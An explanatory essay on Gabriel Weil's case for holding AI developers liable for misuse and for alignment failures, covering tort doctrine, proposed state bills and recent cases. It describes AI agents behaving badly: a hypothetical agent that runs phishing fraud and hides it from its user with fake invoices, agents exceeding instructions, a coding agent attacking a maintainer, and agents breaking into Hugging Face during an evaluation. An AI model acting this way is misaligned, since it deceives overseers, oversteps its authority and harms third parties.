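# Gabriel Weil on developer liability for AI misuse and for harms AI systems cause on their own

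## How tort law treats a harm that passes through someone else's hands

Gabriel Weil is an American law professor who argues that companies building advanced AI should pay for the harm their systems do to outsiders. Harvard College (2026) listed him, when he spoke there, as an associate professor at Touro University's law school and a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. He first set out the argument in January 2024 in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish the paper in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

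Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Someone who causes a car crash, punches a stranger or botches an operation may have committed a tort, and the injured person can sue for damages. Weil approaches tort law through economics. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, he explained that when OpenAI sells a product to a customer, the product may injure a third party. That person never agreed to the risk, and the price does not reflect it. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates it pay.

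The usual way to do that for pollution is a tax. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that AI calls for lawsuits instead. A government can measure a tonne of carbon but can hardly trace a particular climate harm to a particular emission. He expects the reverse with AI, where nobody can say in advance how much risk a system adds, but it will often be clear afterwards which system did the damage. It won't always be clear, though. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a woman whose bank login a thief steals with an AI system's help, and who may never learn that AI was involved.

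Even when the AI system involved is known, something usually comes between its developer and the injury, such as a malicious user, a company that modified the model, or conduct by the system that no one requested. American tort law has general rules for such harms, and most of them are part of negligence law.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Weil listed what a plaintiff must show: the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, the breach was both a factual and a proximate cause of her injury, and the injury was an actual harm, which generally means a physical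 one.

People and companies owe a duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably endanger, whether or not there is a contract. But the duty mainly protects against physical injury and property damage, and Ramakrishnan describes a gap this leaves. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, the developer owed her no duty under current doctrine to prevent the loss, because she lost only money.

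Factual cause is the simpler half of causation. Courts mostly apply the but-for test, which Robertson (2009) describes as a question of whether the defendant's wrongful conduct was necessary for the injury to happen. The plaintiff must persuade the jury that the conduct was more likely than not a cause, which lawyers often express as a probability above fifty per cent.

Every injury has countless factual causes, though, so the law uses proximate cause to limit which ones can lead to liability. The name is misleading because, as Open Casebook notes, the defendant's conduct is often not the cause nearest to the injury in space or time. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that often guides judges but does not bind them, uses the term "scope of liability" instead and calls the older phrase a "poor one" (quoted in Garmisa 2021). Section 29 of the Restatement limits liability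 to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious".

For example, a landlord might leave the lock on the street door broken for months, and an intruder might walk in and attack a tenant. If a working lock would have kept the intruder out, the landlord's neglect is a factual cause of the attack. It is also a proximate cause, because the risk of intruders is what makes leaving a street door unlocked careless. If a courier instead left the building a few seconds earlier because the lock was broken, and collided with a cyclist, the neglect would still pass the but-for test, since a working lock would have delayed him. But the landlord would not be liable to the cyclist, because the risk of such a collision is not what makes leaving the door unlocked careless.

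The intruder in this example is an intervening cause, meaning an act or event that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Section 34 of the Restatement covers cases where a force of nature or another person's independent act also contributed to the injury. It repeats the limit in section 29, and Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) treat it as one application of that general rule. An intervening cause that relieves the earlier actor of liability is called a superseding cause. Whether an intervener's crime is a superseding cause depends on whether it was among the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless.

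Garcia v. Colorado Cab, a suit against a taxi company, depended on these rules. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the company's duty to the man Garcia was rescuing extended to Garcia as well. The case then returned to the court of appeals to consider proximate cause. According to the Colorado Supreme Court (2024), the appeals judges accepted that an intervening cause sometimes breaks the chain of causation. But they said that even an intentional tort or a crime does not break it if the act was foreseeable and the harm was among the reasonably foreseeable risks of the company's conduct or of the rescue.

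Much then depends on how one describes the harm. Suppose the landlord's intruder tampers with the gas main in the cellar and blows up the house across the road. The harm sounds foreseeable if described as an intruder injuring people, but not if described as a stranger using the gas supply to destroy a neighbouring house. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects the same dispute in AI cases, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and developers pointing to the novelty of the exact chain of events. Weil sides with the plaintiffs and wants judges, at the proximate-cause stage, to hold a developer liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. Abungu would have courts accept as a general rule, at the earlier duty stage, that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse.

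Van der Merwe and colleagues report that the modern trend is to excuse a defendant for a third party's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Public warnings from AI experts and AI companies' own acknowledgements make that defence harder to argue. But van der Merwe and colleagues also call foreseeability pliable. Judges sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and some have openly shielded gun manufacturers from suits over plainly foreseeable misuse.

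### Liability without carelessness

Some activities carry strict liability, under which the defendant pays however careful he was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a dynamite blast that hits a passer-by with rubble and a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand. Lawyers call blasting and keeping tigers abnormally dangerous activities because they are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. Courts also consider how valuable the activity is to society.

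Strict liability has a limit similar to section 29's, covering only the kind of harm that made the activity dangerous. A tiger's owner is liable for bites without proof of fault, but a visitor who slips on the tiger's water bowl has to prove negligence.

Weil thinks that frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, belongs in the class of abnormally dangerous activities. Precedent only partly supports him. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to this class and typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's control. That refusal could matter a good deal for developers, since a model usually does its damage while a customer is using it.

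Weil expects little from products liability, even though lawyers describe it as strict and it already reaches manufacturers. It applies to products but not services, and the line between them follows policy more than common sense. For example, a pharmacist provides a service, but a salon that gives a perm sells the customer the chemicals. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product, although Abungu sees courts and policymakers growing more willing to call AI systems products. Products liability also covers only commercial sellers, which in Weil's view excludes free models and models fine-tuned (trained further) for a single client.

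If an AI system does qualify as a product, the plaintiff must still show a defect, and the law recognises three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a unit's departure from its own specification, such as a faulty brake on a new car, and the maker is liable for it however good its quality control. The nearest AI equivalent would be shipping a copy of the model with the wrong weights (the numbers that training produces), which few people worry about. Weil thinks claims over defective warnings will not achieve much either, since companies can attach disclaimers to everything. The third kind is a design defect, where a court considers whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, and weighs the added safety against any increase in price or loss of performance. This is very close to judging whether the developer took reasonable care. The plaintiff does not have to identify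 a careless person, which helps with evidence, but she still loses if no known design would have prevented the injury.

### Why Weil finds negligence too narrow

Weil criticizes how courts handle breach in practice. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), he observes that when the driver of an SUV runs over a pedestrian, courts look at whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. They do not consider whether the trip was worth the danger it posed to other people, or whether the driver could have managed with a lighter car, even though both choices affected the risk to the pedestrian.

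He expects judges to treat AI developers the same way, by looking for an established safety technique that the company failed to use and that would have prevented the injury. He does not expect them to examine whether it was reasonable to build and release a system with those capabilities at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. Before GPT-5 came out, Weil imagined a case in which OpenAI ran all the standard tests on the model, but someone bypassed its safeguards and used it for an enormous internet scam. He thought OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were likely to fail.

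As Weil acknowledges, negligence can reach somewhat further than this suggests. Matching the rest of the industry does not prove reasonable care. If someone has demonstrated a cheap and effective precaution and no company has adopted it, a court may find that they are all behaving unreasonably. Strict liability can make a company pay even when the necessary precaution does not exist yet, which negligence cannot do. It therefore gives the company a reason to look for one, or to delay a release until somebody finds it.

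The narrow inquiry depends on predicting what judges will do, and they have only begun to hear tort suits over general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, thinks courts can adapt it. He proposes that a model's plain malfunction should be enough by itself to put the question of breach before a jury. That would help a plaintiff who cannot find the careless step in a developer's records, but Weil has in mind cases where the jury concludes that there was no careless step, and the proposal would not help there.

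### Which harms call for a stricter rule

Weil would limit strict liability and leave harm to users mostly to existing law. The suit over Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, shows why. A family sued the company after the suicide of a young user who had become infatuated with one of its chatbots. A federal court refused to dismiss the case in 2025, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle it and four related suits, according to Ramakrishnan.

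Weil treated this as a harm within the commercial relationship. Customers who fear such harm can leave, so the company already has some reason to prevent it, and its terms of service can in principle disclose the risk and say who bears it. He accepted that courts may want to step in when users know too little or, as here, when the user is a minor. Otherwise he was content with ordinary negligence. His reliance on contract is the weak part of this argument. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods decades ago, but software users are still subject to them despite having almost no power to negotiate.

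His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, then changed the facts so that the victims were third parties: the user tells the chatbot that he is thinking of a public rampage, gets an equivocal answer, and goes ahead. Under the scope limit, Weil still would not make the developer strictly liable for the deaths. He said that we do not generally hold a person responsible for giving a half-encouraging reply to a friend who floated a murder, and that the possibility of bad encouragement is not what makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous. A suit filed against OpenAI in December 2025 comes close to the hypothetical, and its allegations resemble a case Ramakrishnan describes, in which a chatbot endorses a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her. Ramakrishnan would let such a plaintiff reach the jury on the chatbot's behaviour alone.

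For harms to third parties more generally, Weil's rule depends on what went wrong. In a capability failure, the system tries to do what its user wants and does it badly, as when a driverless car misjudges a turn or a medical system misses a diagnosis. Weil would hold the AI in these cases to the standard for a human doing the same job. Human drivers are not strictly liable for their crashes, though he added that perhaps they should be, and a stricter rule for machines would slow the spread of technology that on average prevents injuries and deaths. Labenz objected that Waymo's cars were, on figures he had seen, nearly ten times safer than human drivers, and that the public would insist on something like that margin. Weil replied that the level of safety the public demands before accepting a technology is a separate matter from the standard a court should apply after an accident. He would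 keep the human standard only while machines compete with people, and raise it to match what machines can do once they have taken over a function entirely. Even under the human standard, a car that is safer on average will sometimes hit a person whom a competent driver would have avoided, and its maker should then expect to pay.

For misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, Weil would apply strict liability only if the risks to outsiders outweigh the benefits to them, and negligence otherwise.

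Weil is strictest about alignment failures, in which the system pursues a goal its user never gave it or uses means the user would have rejected. If such a failure injures a third party, he would hold the developer liable for all foreseeable harm, no matter how careful the developer was, and would have courts read "foreseeable" broadly.

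## When an AI system does harm that its user did not ask for

In Weil's main example of an alignment failure, a user tells an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) to start a profitable internet business and gives it no other instructions. The agent works out that the easiest way to make money is to send phishing emails, steal the identities of people who fall for them and run up charges on their credit cards. It sends the user fake invoices for a legitimate business, so a user who checks on it with reasonable care finds nothing wrong. On The Cognitive Revolution, Weil added a version in which the agent scams people to pay for its own scientific experiments.

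The victims may have nobody they can sue successfully. The agent is not a legal person, so they cannot sue it. The user took reasonable care, so a negligence claim against him fails. To win against the developer, they must identify a specific precaution that it neglected and that would have prevented the fraud, and Weil points out that they may not be able to. Yet a human who did the same thing would plainly owe them damages. Weil argues that if the user and anyone who modified the system are innocent, the developer should pay, however careful it was.

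The example depends on the user being blameless. A jury might well decide that the user was careless to give an autonomous system an open-ended order to make money and then rely on its paperwork. The user would then be liable for negligence, though he might not have enough money to pay. But the better an agent is at hiding what it does, the less a careful user's checks will find, so the gap in liability that worries Weil should widen as agents improve.

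Nathan Labenz, who was interviewing him, suggested a harder case, in which a user asks a coding agent for a script that queries another company's online service "as fast as possible". The service limits how many requests each account can make, so the agent opens a thousand accounts. The service crashes, and its owner loses a big contract. Weil called this an edge case. He thought the owner might have a contract claim if the service's terms allowed only one account per customer. He also found it plausible that a human who did this would be liable for negligence, which could support a claim over the agent's conduct. Asking for maximum speed comes fairly close to inviting the agent to get round a limit on requests, whereas asking for a business does not suggest identity theft. The owner could perhaps also have protected its service better.

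### Two routes to strict liability

Weil sees two ways for a court to hold the developer liable without proof of negligence. One is to classify frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. In his 2024 paper, he considers such development clearly uncommon because training these models takes enormous computing resources. He expects a dispute over whether it remains highly risky even with reasonable care, though he thinks the evidence suggests that it does. He concedes that applying the label to any software project would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and that a mechanical reading of existing law would probably not produce that result.

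Weil was a little bolder by 2025, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that treating some software development like blasting would not be much of an innovation for judges who understood the risks as he does. But he still thought most judges would find the idea weird, and he did not expect them to adopt it by default.

Even if courts treated frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, the phishing victims might not be able to rely on strict liability. It covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous, so a tiger's owner is not strictly liable when someone trips over the tiger's water bowl. A court might accept that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous because it could cause a catastrophe, and then decide that credit card fraud is a different kind of harm. Weil would presumably reply that the danger lies in systems pursuing goals, or using methods, that nobody wanted, and that the fraud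 is a small instance of it. That reply seems right for the phishing agent, but the court would have to accept his account of why frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, not just that it is.

The other route borrows vicarious liability from employment law. Under that doctrine, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. Weil notes that an AI system cannot commit a tort, so there is nothing for an employer to be liable for. A court would first need a theory under which the system's own conduct could count as a tort.

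It is also unclear who the employer would be. The user gives the orders, so he seems a more natural candidate than the developer. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving work to pursue personal business. An employer is generally not liable for what happens on a frolic. If the user is the employer, the comparison explains why he should not be liable for the phishing, but not why the developer should be. Yao combines the comparison with strict product liability, which again raises the question of whether software is a product.

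### What the developer has to foresee

Weil's strict liability would still cover only foreseeable harm, but he defines "foreseeable" broadly. The phishing agent's harm would count if a reasonable developer could expect agents to pursue a goal by means their users would reject, even if the agent's developer had not predicted the fake invoices or the phishing itself.

Abungu broadly agrees and adds that developers should not benefit from their systems' unpredictability. Engineers who use reinforcement learning specify a reward, and the model learns its own ways of earning it. They can't predict what the model will do in every situation, but they accept this because the method improves performance. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let the company then argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. He considers the objection that opacity is simply a property of very complex systems, and answers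 that the complexity results from design choices and that more careful choices would reduce it. This answer is less convincing if nobody knows how to build an equally capable system that people can understand. Even then, the company chose to build and release the system, a decision that Weil says courts will not examine in negligence cases.

Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause largely unchanged, because he thinks juries already treat both sides fairly on those questions. He worries that judges dismiss cases earlier, when they decide whether the developer owed the plaintiff a duty. At this stage, Oregon courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska start from the same presumption but let policy considerations defeat it, while New York courts look closely at the facts of each case.

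Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Under the New York approach, the developer could argue that no one could have anticipated that exact error, and might win before a jury heard the case. Under Abungu's general rule, the claim would go ahead. The family would still have to prove that the developer was careless, so the rule would not help anyone hurt by a system whose developer took every reasonable precaution. It also covers only personal injury, so it would not help the phishing victims, whose loss is financial.

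Yao makes a different objection, that general foreseeability may show that the developer owed some duty of care but does not settle how to divide fault between the people involved. Yao cites a *New York Times* story about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Anyone could have foreseen that an agent might overstep its instructions, but a court can't determine from that how much of the blame belongs to the man who gave it so much freedom. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

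Weil's rule makes this inquiry unnecessary when everyone but the developer is innocent, as in the phishing case. It helps less in the case of the thousand accounts, where the user's instruction contributed to the harm.

### The New York and Rhode Island bills

Courts announce rules only when they decide cases, and Weil worries that AI companies will make their most important decisions before the first rulings. He has therefore worked with state legislators on bills that would set the rules in advance. Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that June. In Rhode Island, Weil helped design Senator Victoria Gu's bill, S 358. The Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) presents it as a response to accidental harms. Representative Lauren Carson sponsored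 a House bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), which has nearly the same operative wording as the New York bill.

Both bills apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and H 5224 also covers some fine-tuned versions. The threshold doesn't measure ability, so an equally capable model trained with less computing power or money would fall below it.

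A developer above the threshold would be strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, provided the injuries "satisfy the actual harm element of an ordinary negligence claim". Weil wrote that S 358 would cover the phishing case, but coverage is uncertain if S 358 shares this wording with the New York bill and H 5224. He has explained actual harm as physical injury, and the phishing victims lost money. They could argue that stolen money counts as actual harm, and that the usual bar on financial claims concerns the duty of care, which strict liability makes irrelevant. A court might agree, but the drafters could have made this much clearer.

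The bills also exclude defamation. Yao describes a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Neither bill would help him sue for defamation, even if nobody had told the agent to write the attack.

The central clause requires the model to have caused the injury, both factually and proximately, through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. This avoids the problem with vicarious liability, because the court can judge the conduct as if a person had committed it. Fraud and many other torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. If a human acting the same way would have had the necessary state of mind, the court presumes the system had it too. The developer can offer evidence against the presumption but cannot argue that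 AI systems have no mental states at all.

The plaintiff must also show that neither the user nor any intermediary who modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. This condition matters particularly for open-weight models. It also leaves deliberate misuse to existing law, partly because Weil thought liability for misuse would be harder to defend politically.

Finally, the developer has two defences. It can show that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or that the injury came from a capability failure for which a human would not have been liable. These defences add little in the 2025 bills, because the plaintiff must first prove that a human would have been liable.

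The bills have made little progress. According to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), the New York bill went back to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2026. Gu's bill died on 20 June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). Carson tried again in February 2026 with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), and on 26 March the committee recommended holding it for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

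Carson's new version is much broader. It has no size threshold, so anyone who trains or fine-tunes any AI system counts as a developer. It now lets users bring claims too, whereas Weil focuses on third parties. It also drops the reference to actual harm, which should make claims easier for the phishing victims.

But H 8052 also protects developers in a way the earlier bills did not, because its two defences are "absolute" and defeat claims under existing law as well. For example, a pedestrian injured by a driverless car that drove as well as a competent human might have a products liability claim today if she can show that a safer design was available. Under H 8052, she could lose that claim. The defences also still refer to a "covered model", a term the new bill no longer defines.

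### When everyone knows that agents misbehave

As agents become more familiar, the condition about what a user could reasonably have anticipated may exclude more cases from strict liability. If it becomes common knowledge that agents sometimes lie or break rules to finish a task, the developer of the phishing agent could argue that its customer should have anticipated the fraud. If the court agreed, the developer would not be strictly liable under the New York bill.

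The user would not necessarily become liable instead, because someone can anticipate a risk and still handle it carefully. He may have known that agents sometimes cheat, checked the accounts carefully for that reason, and still have been unable to spot the fake invoices. The victims would again have to identify a precaution that the developer had failed to take. The bill would therefore protect people less from rogue behaviour as it became more common.

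One reading of the text avoids this. The condition refers to "that conduct", which could mean this agent's identity theft rather than misbehaviour in general. But Weil also wants courts to define risks broadly when they consider what the developer could foresee. The victims would therefore need the court to describe what happened broadly for the developer and narrowly for the user. There are decent reasons to treat the two differently, since the developer trained and tested the system and can change it, while the user sees only part of what it does. But the bill does not state this distinction, and a judge might apply the same idea of foreseeability to both.

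H 8052 largely fixes the problem. It replaces the words about reasonable anticipation with a requirement that the conduct was not "a consequence of negligence" by the user or an intermediary. General awareness that agents misbehave would no longer free the developer from liability. The user or an intermediary would have to have been careless, and the victims could sue that party.

Two difficulties remain under either wording. A careless user may have no money, and the victims would then lose a solvent defendant because an insolvent one was also at fault. In Weil's account of S 358, the plaintiff also has to prove that the user and any intermediaries were innocent. A victim of identity theft could therefore have to get records from people she has never met.

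### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the evaluation organisation METR (August 2026) found that hundreds of the agents joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) reported that Anthropic models had also broken into other companies and that it was legally unclear who should pay.

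Under Weil's rule, the answer for Hugging Face is fairly clear. The company was a third party, and a human who broke into its systems would have committed a tort. If nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to break in, this was an alignment failure, and OpenAI would owe compensation for the foreseeable harm even if its precautions had been reasonable. No outside customer or modifier was involved, so OpenAI would have nobody to dispute with over who should pay.

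The New York bill fits the incident less well. OpenAI was testing its own agents, so it was arguably the user as well as the developer. If it could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, the bill's strict liability would not apply. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). That allegation supports a claim based on carelessness, but it would undermine a strict liability claim under the New York wording. The victim can at least make both arguments against a company that is both developer and user, whereas two separate companies can each say that the other should have seen the harm coming.

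Yao explains that under a California law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself simply by saying that the system acted autonomously. The law does not settle how to divide responsibility among those companies. It also does not create strict liability, so a developer in the phishing case could still argue that it took reasonable care.

The question has become more pressing because the federal government may rely on lawsuits instead of regulation. In August, Axios noted in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that lawsuits were one of the main ways to get redress while federal AI legislation moved slowly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that by October the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, although experts warned that existing law might not cover rogue agents.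 Later that month, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for changes that would hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

### Paying for near misses

Weil would have courts award punitive damages in near-miss cases to reflect the risk the developer took of a much larger catastrophe. Compensation after a true catastrophe could bankrupt the developer many times over, and there might be no working court to order it. In his example of a near miss, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil counts this as a near miss because a system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse. For his proposal to work, near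 misses have to be common enough. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion harm, which is an expected loss of $10 billion, and damages for a near miss are limited to $1 trillion, the most anyone can insure. There must then be a 1-in-100 chance of a near miss for the expected damages to reach $10 billion too. The $1 trillion figure is optimistic. Weil told AXRP that current policies cover at most around $10 billion, and with that limit a near miss would have to be certain. He thinks insurers could go higher, and that weaker incentives might be enough if the necessary precautions are cheap. Current law also requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so a developer that had taken reasonable care would not owe them unless courts or legislators changed the rule.

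## When a person uses an AI system to do harm

When someone uses an AI system to commit a crime, the victim can sue the criminal, but this is often pointless. Nathan Labenz told Weil on The Cognitive Revolution that he had cloned the voices of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Taylor Swift on services that make automated phone calls. In one test, the cloned Swift voice asked for donations to food banks. A real scammer could do this from a country beyond the reach of American courts, or have no money to pay a judgment. Labenz thought the calling company, at least, should have something to lose.

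Weil partly agreed and proposed a two-step test. A court would first decide whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. If so, the developer would be liable for negligence. If the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, it would be strictly liable only if the activity's risks to outsiders exceeded its benefits to them.

### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

Weil starts with ordinary negligence law, using the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, as a rough guide. Under the formula, a company acts unreasonably if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

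Labenz mentioned a real precaution, Anthropic's "constitutional classifier", which runs alongside the main model and cuts off dangerous answers. As he remembered it, the classifier added a single-digit percentage to computing costs and made dangerous biological answers at least ten times rarer. If, to use invented figures, such a filter costs $20 million a year, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster without it, the expected harm without the filter is $100 million a year. Removing nine-tenths of that harm saves $90 million, so leaving the filter out is unreasonable. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the filter would save only $900,000 a year, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

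The burden should also include what legitimate users lose. When Labenz used Claude to evaluate charities, the classifier cut off its answers about proposals to prepare for biological threats. Weil acknowledges that courts rarely have good numbers for any of this. The plaintiff must also show that the precaution would have prevented her own injury, so someone who lost money to a scam that used a cloned voice could not base her claim on a missing biology filter.

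Falling below the industry's usual standard is evidence of carelessness, though meeting it is not a full defence. Labenz asked whether firms that host other companies' models now had to run classifiers because Anthropic did. Weil replied that negligence law does not require every company to match the most careful one, but that if most of the industry ran classifiers, that would be strong evidence that a firm without them was careless.

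Dean Ball, a policy writer who is sceptical of tort liability for AI, describes a possible compromise in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, in which companies or a standards body would set best practices and any company that met them would be safe from suits. This would give developers more certainty. But if the companies wrote the standard and left out a cheap filter, a victim could no longer argue that they should all have used it.

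The first step also leaves many jailbreaks uncovered. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets around a model's safeguards, and Weil notes that people routinely jailbreak even models that run only on the developer's own servers. A successful jailbreak does not prove that the developer was careless. If the developer had used every reasonable defence, the victim would have to rely on the second step.

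### When reasonable safeguards fail

Weil usually doesn't object to strict liability for useful activities, because a company can pay for the harm out of its profits. He is more cautious about misuse because the same capability often helps both honest users and criminals. If many of the benefits go to people who never pay the developer, its profits may not cover the harm even when releasing the system is good for society.

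The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars. In this example, the developer's profit captures everything its customers gain, and the misuse harm remains after every reasonable safeguard. The last two columns show which rule would apply if a court compared the harm with outsiders' benefits alone, or with all benefits, including the profit.

| Profit | Outsiders' benefit | Misuse harm | Net value to society | Developer's profit after paying for the harm | Rule, counting outsiders' benefit | Rule, counting all benefits |
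|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | −3 | Negligence | Negligence |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | −3 | Strict | Strict |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | −3 | Strict | Negligence |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Strict | Negligence |

In the first row, strict liability would turn the developer's profit of 2 into a loss of 3. The developer would not release the model, and society would lose something worth 7. Weil's test avoids this by applying negligence, but the victims then bear the 5 in harm themselves. In the second row, the release would leave society worse off by 2, and strict liability rightly stops it.

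The third row shows that the test is ambiguous. Weil first compared the risks to outsiders with the benefits to outsiders. A few minutes later, he said strict liability should apply if the "social benefits are not large enough to justify the risks", which seems to include the developer's profit. Under the first wording, the harm of 5 exceeds the benefits to outsiders of 4, so strict liability applies and stops a release worth 1 to society. Under the second, the total benefits of 6 exceed the harm of 5, so the release goes ahead.

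The second wording leads to the right release decision in all four rows, but in the last row the first wording has the advantage of compensating the victims. The developer there can pay for all the harm and still make a profit of 1, so strict liability would not stop the release. Under the second wording, the victims would get nothing. A better test might be whether strict liability would stop a release that is good for society, though this test would treat a struggling company more leniently than a profitable one that did the same harm.

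Weil worries about strict liability only if the developer has no cost-effective way to reduce the risk without losing much of the benefit, a condition the table leaves out. Suppose that in the first row, research costing 1 would produce a safeguard that cut the harm from 5 to 0.5 and left the benefits intact. A strictly liable developer would then pay 1.5, keep 0.5 of its profit and release a safer model. Under negligence, it would have much less reason to do the research.

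The result also depends on which activity the court evaluates. Weil said it could be training a model, releasing it or building a calling agent. Labenz expected the benefits of most such tools to outweigh the harm, since small businesses could use calling agents to book appointments at any hour. A service that let strangers imitate celebrities without permission would be much harder to defend. Weil would also count the safety lessons from releasing models gradually as a benefit to outsiders.

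All this makes the test difficult to apply. In his 2024 reply to critics, Weil argued that strict liability was easier for courts than negligence because they would not have to decide what reasonable care required. But his test for misuse requires them to make that decision and then estimate the activity's social value.

### The criminal as an intervening cause

As with the landlord's broken lock, a criminal's decision to misuse a model does not normally break the chain of causation in a negligence case if the missing safeguard was meant to prevent that kind of crime. If a calling company carelessly lets anyone clone a celebrity's voice, the risk of fraud is one reason its conduct is careless.

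Courts can still reject the claim earlier by finding that the company owed no duty. Ramakrishnan cites a comment in the Restatement (Third) on ordinary commercial activities that third parties may abuse. Courts have ruled, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences, even though some will drive badly. A judge who saw releasing a model as equally ordinary might never consider whether a filter was reasonable.

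Strict liability raises a different problem. Section 522 of the older Restatement (Second) keeps a defendant strictly liable when harm results from the unexpected "innocent, negligent or reckless conduct of a third person". It does not mention intentional conduct, so it leaves open whether strict liability applies when a criminal causes the harm deliberately. In Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held a company strictly liable after thieves blew up its explosives store to conceal their theft. That decision helps Weil, but the company was storing the explosives itself.

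Sellers have a stronger defence, since courts rarely extend this kind of strict liability to dangerous items that have left the seller's control. In Burkett v. Freedom Arms (1985), a gun case that Ramakrishnan cites, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not the result of improper use. Misuse is improper use, so this reasoning would defeat Weil's second step in most cases. He has a better argument when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer, unlike a gun seller, has not handed the product over. That argument does not apply to open-weight models, which developers do hand over.

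Labenz's example of a user who goes on a rampage and kills people after a chatbot half-encourages him raises the question of how far a developer is responsible for a human decision. Weil would not impose strict liability in that case. He did not regard it as misuse and thought it might be an alignment failure. He also saw a free speech argument for the developer but did not want to rely on it heavily. But he suggested that a developer might be liable if its system had no way to report a threat.

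Labenz answered that AI companies publish detailed specifications of how their models should behave. He thought it looked like a product defect if a model responded to distressed users differently than its company said it should. Weil did not rule out such a claim but expected it to be difficult. He knew of no products liability case that a plaintiff had won when another person's actions brought about the harm in this way.

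Ramakrishnan treats the court's refusal to dismiss the Character.AI case as early evidence that plaintiffs can get to a jury when a chatbot behaves egregiously. But the person who died in that case was the user, so the ruling did not settle whether a user's decision to kill someone else breaks the chain of causation. First County Bank v. OpenAI, a December 2025 suit that resembles Ramakrishnan's example of a psychotic man who kills his mother, raises that question more directly. If violence is one of the dangers that make it careless to endorse a psychotic user's delusions, the killing should not relieve the developer of liability for negligence. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the man would probably not have killed without the chatbot, which may be hard if he was already dangerously ill.

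### Phone companies and steak knives

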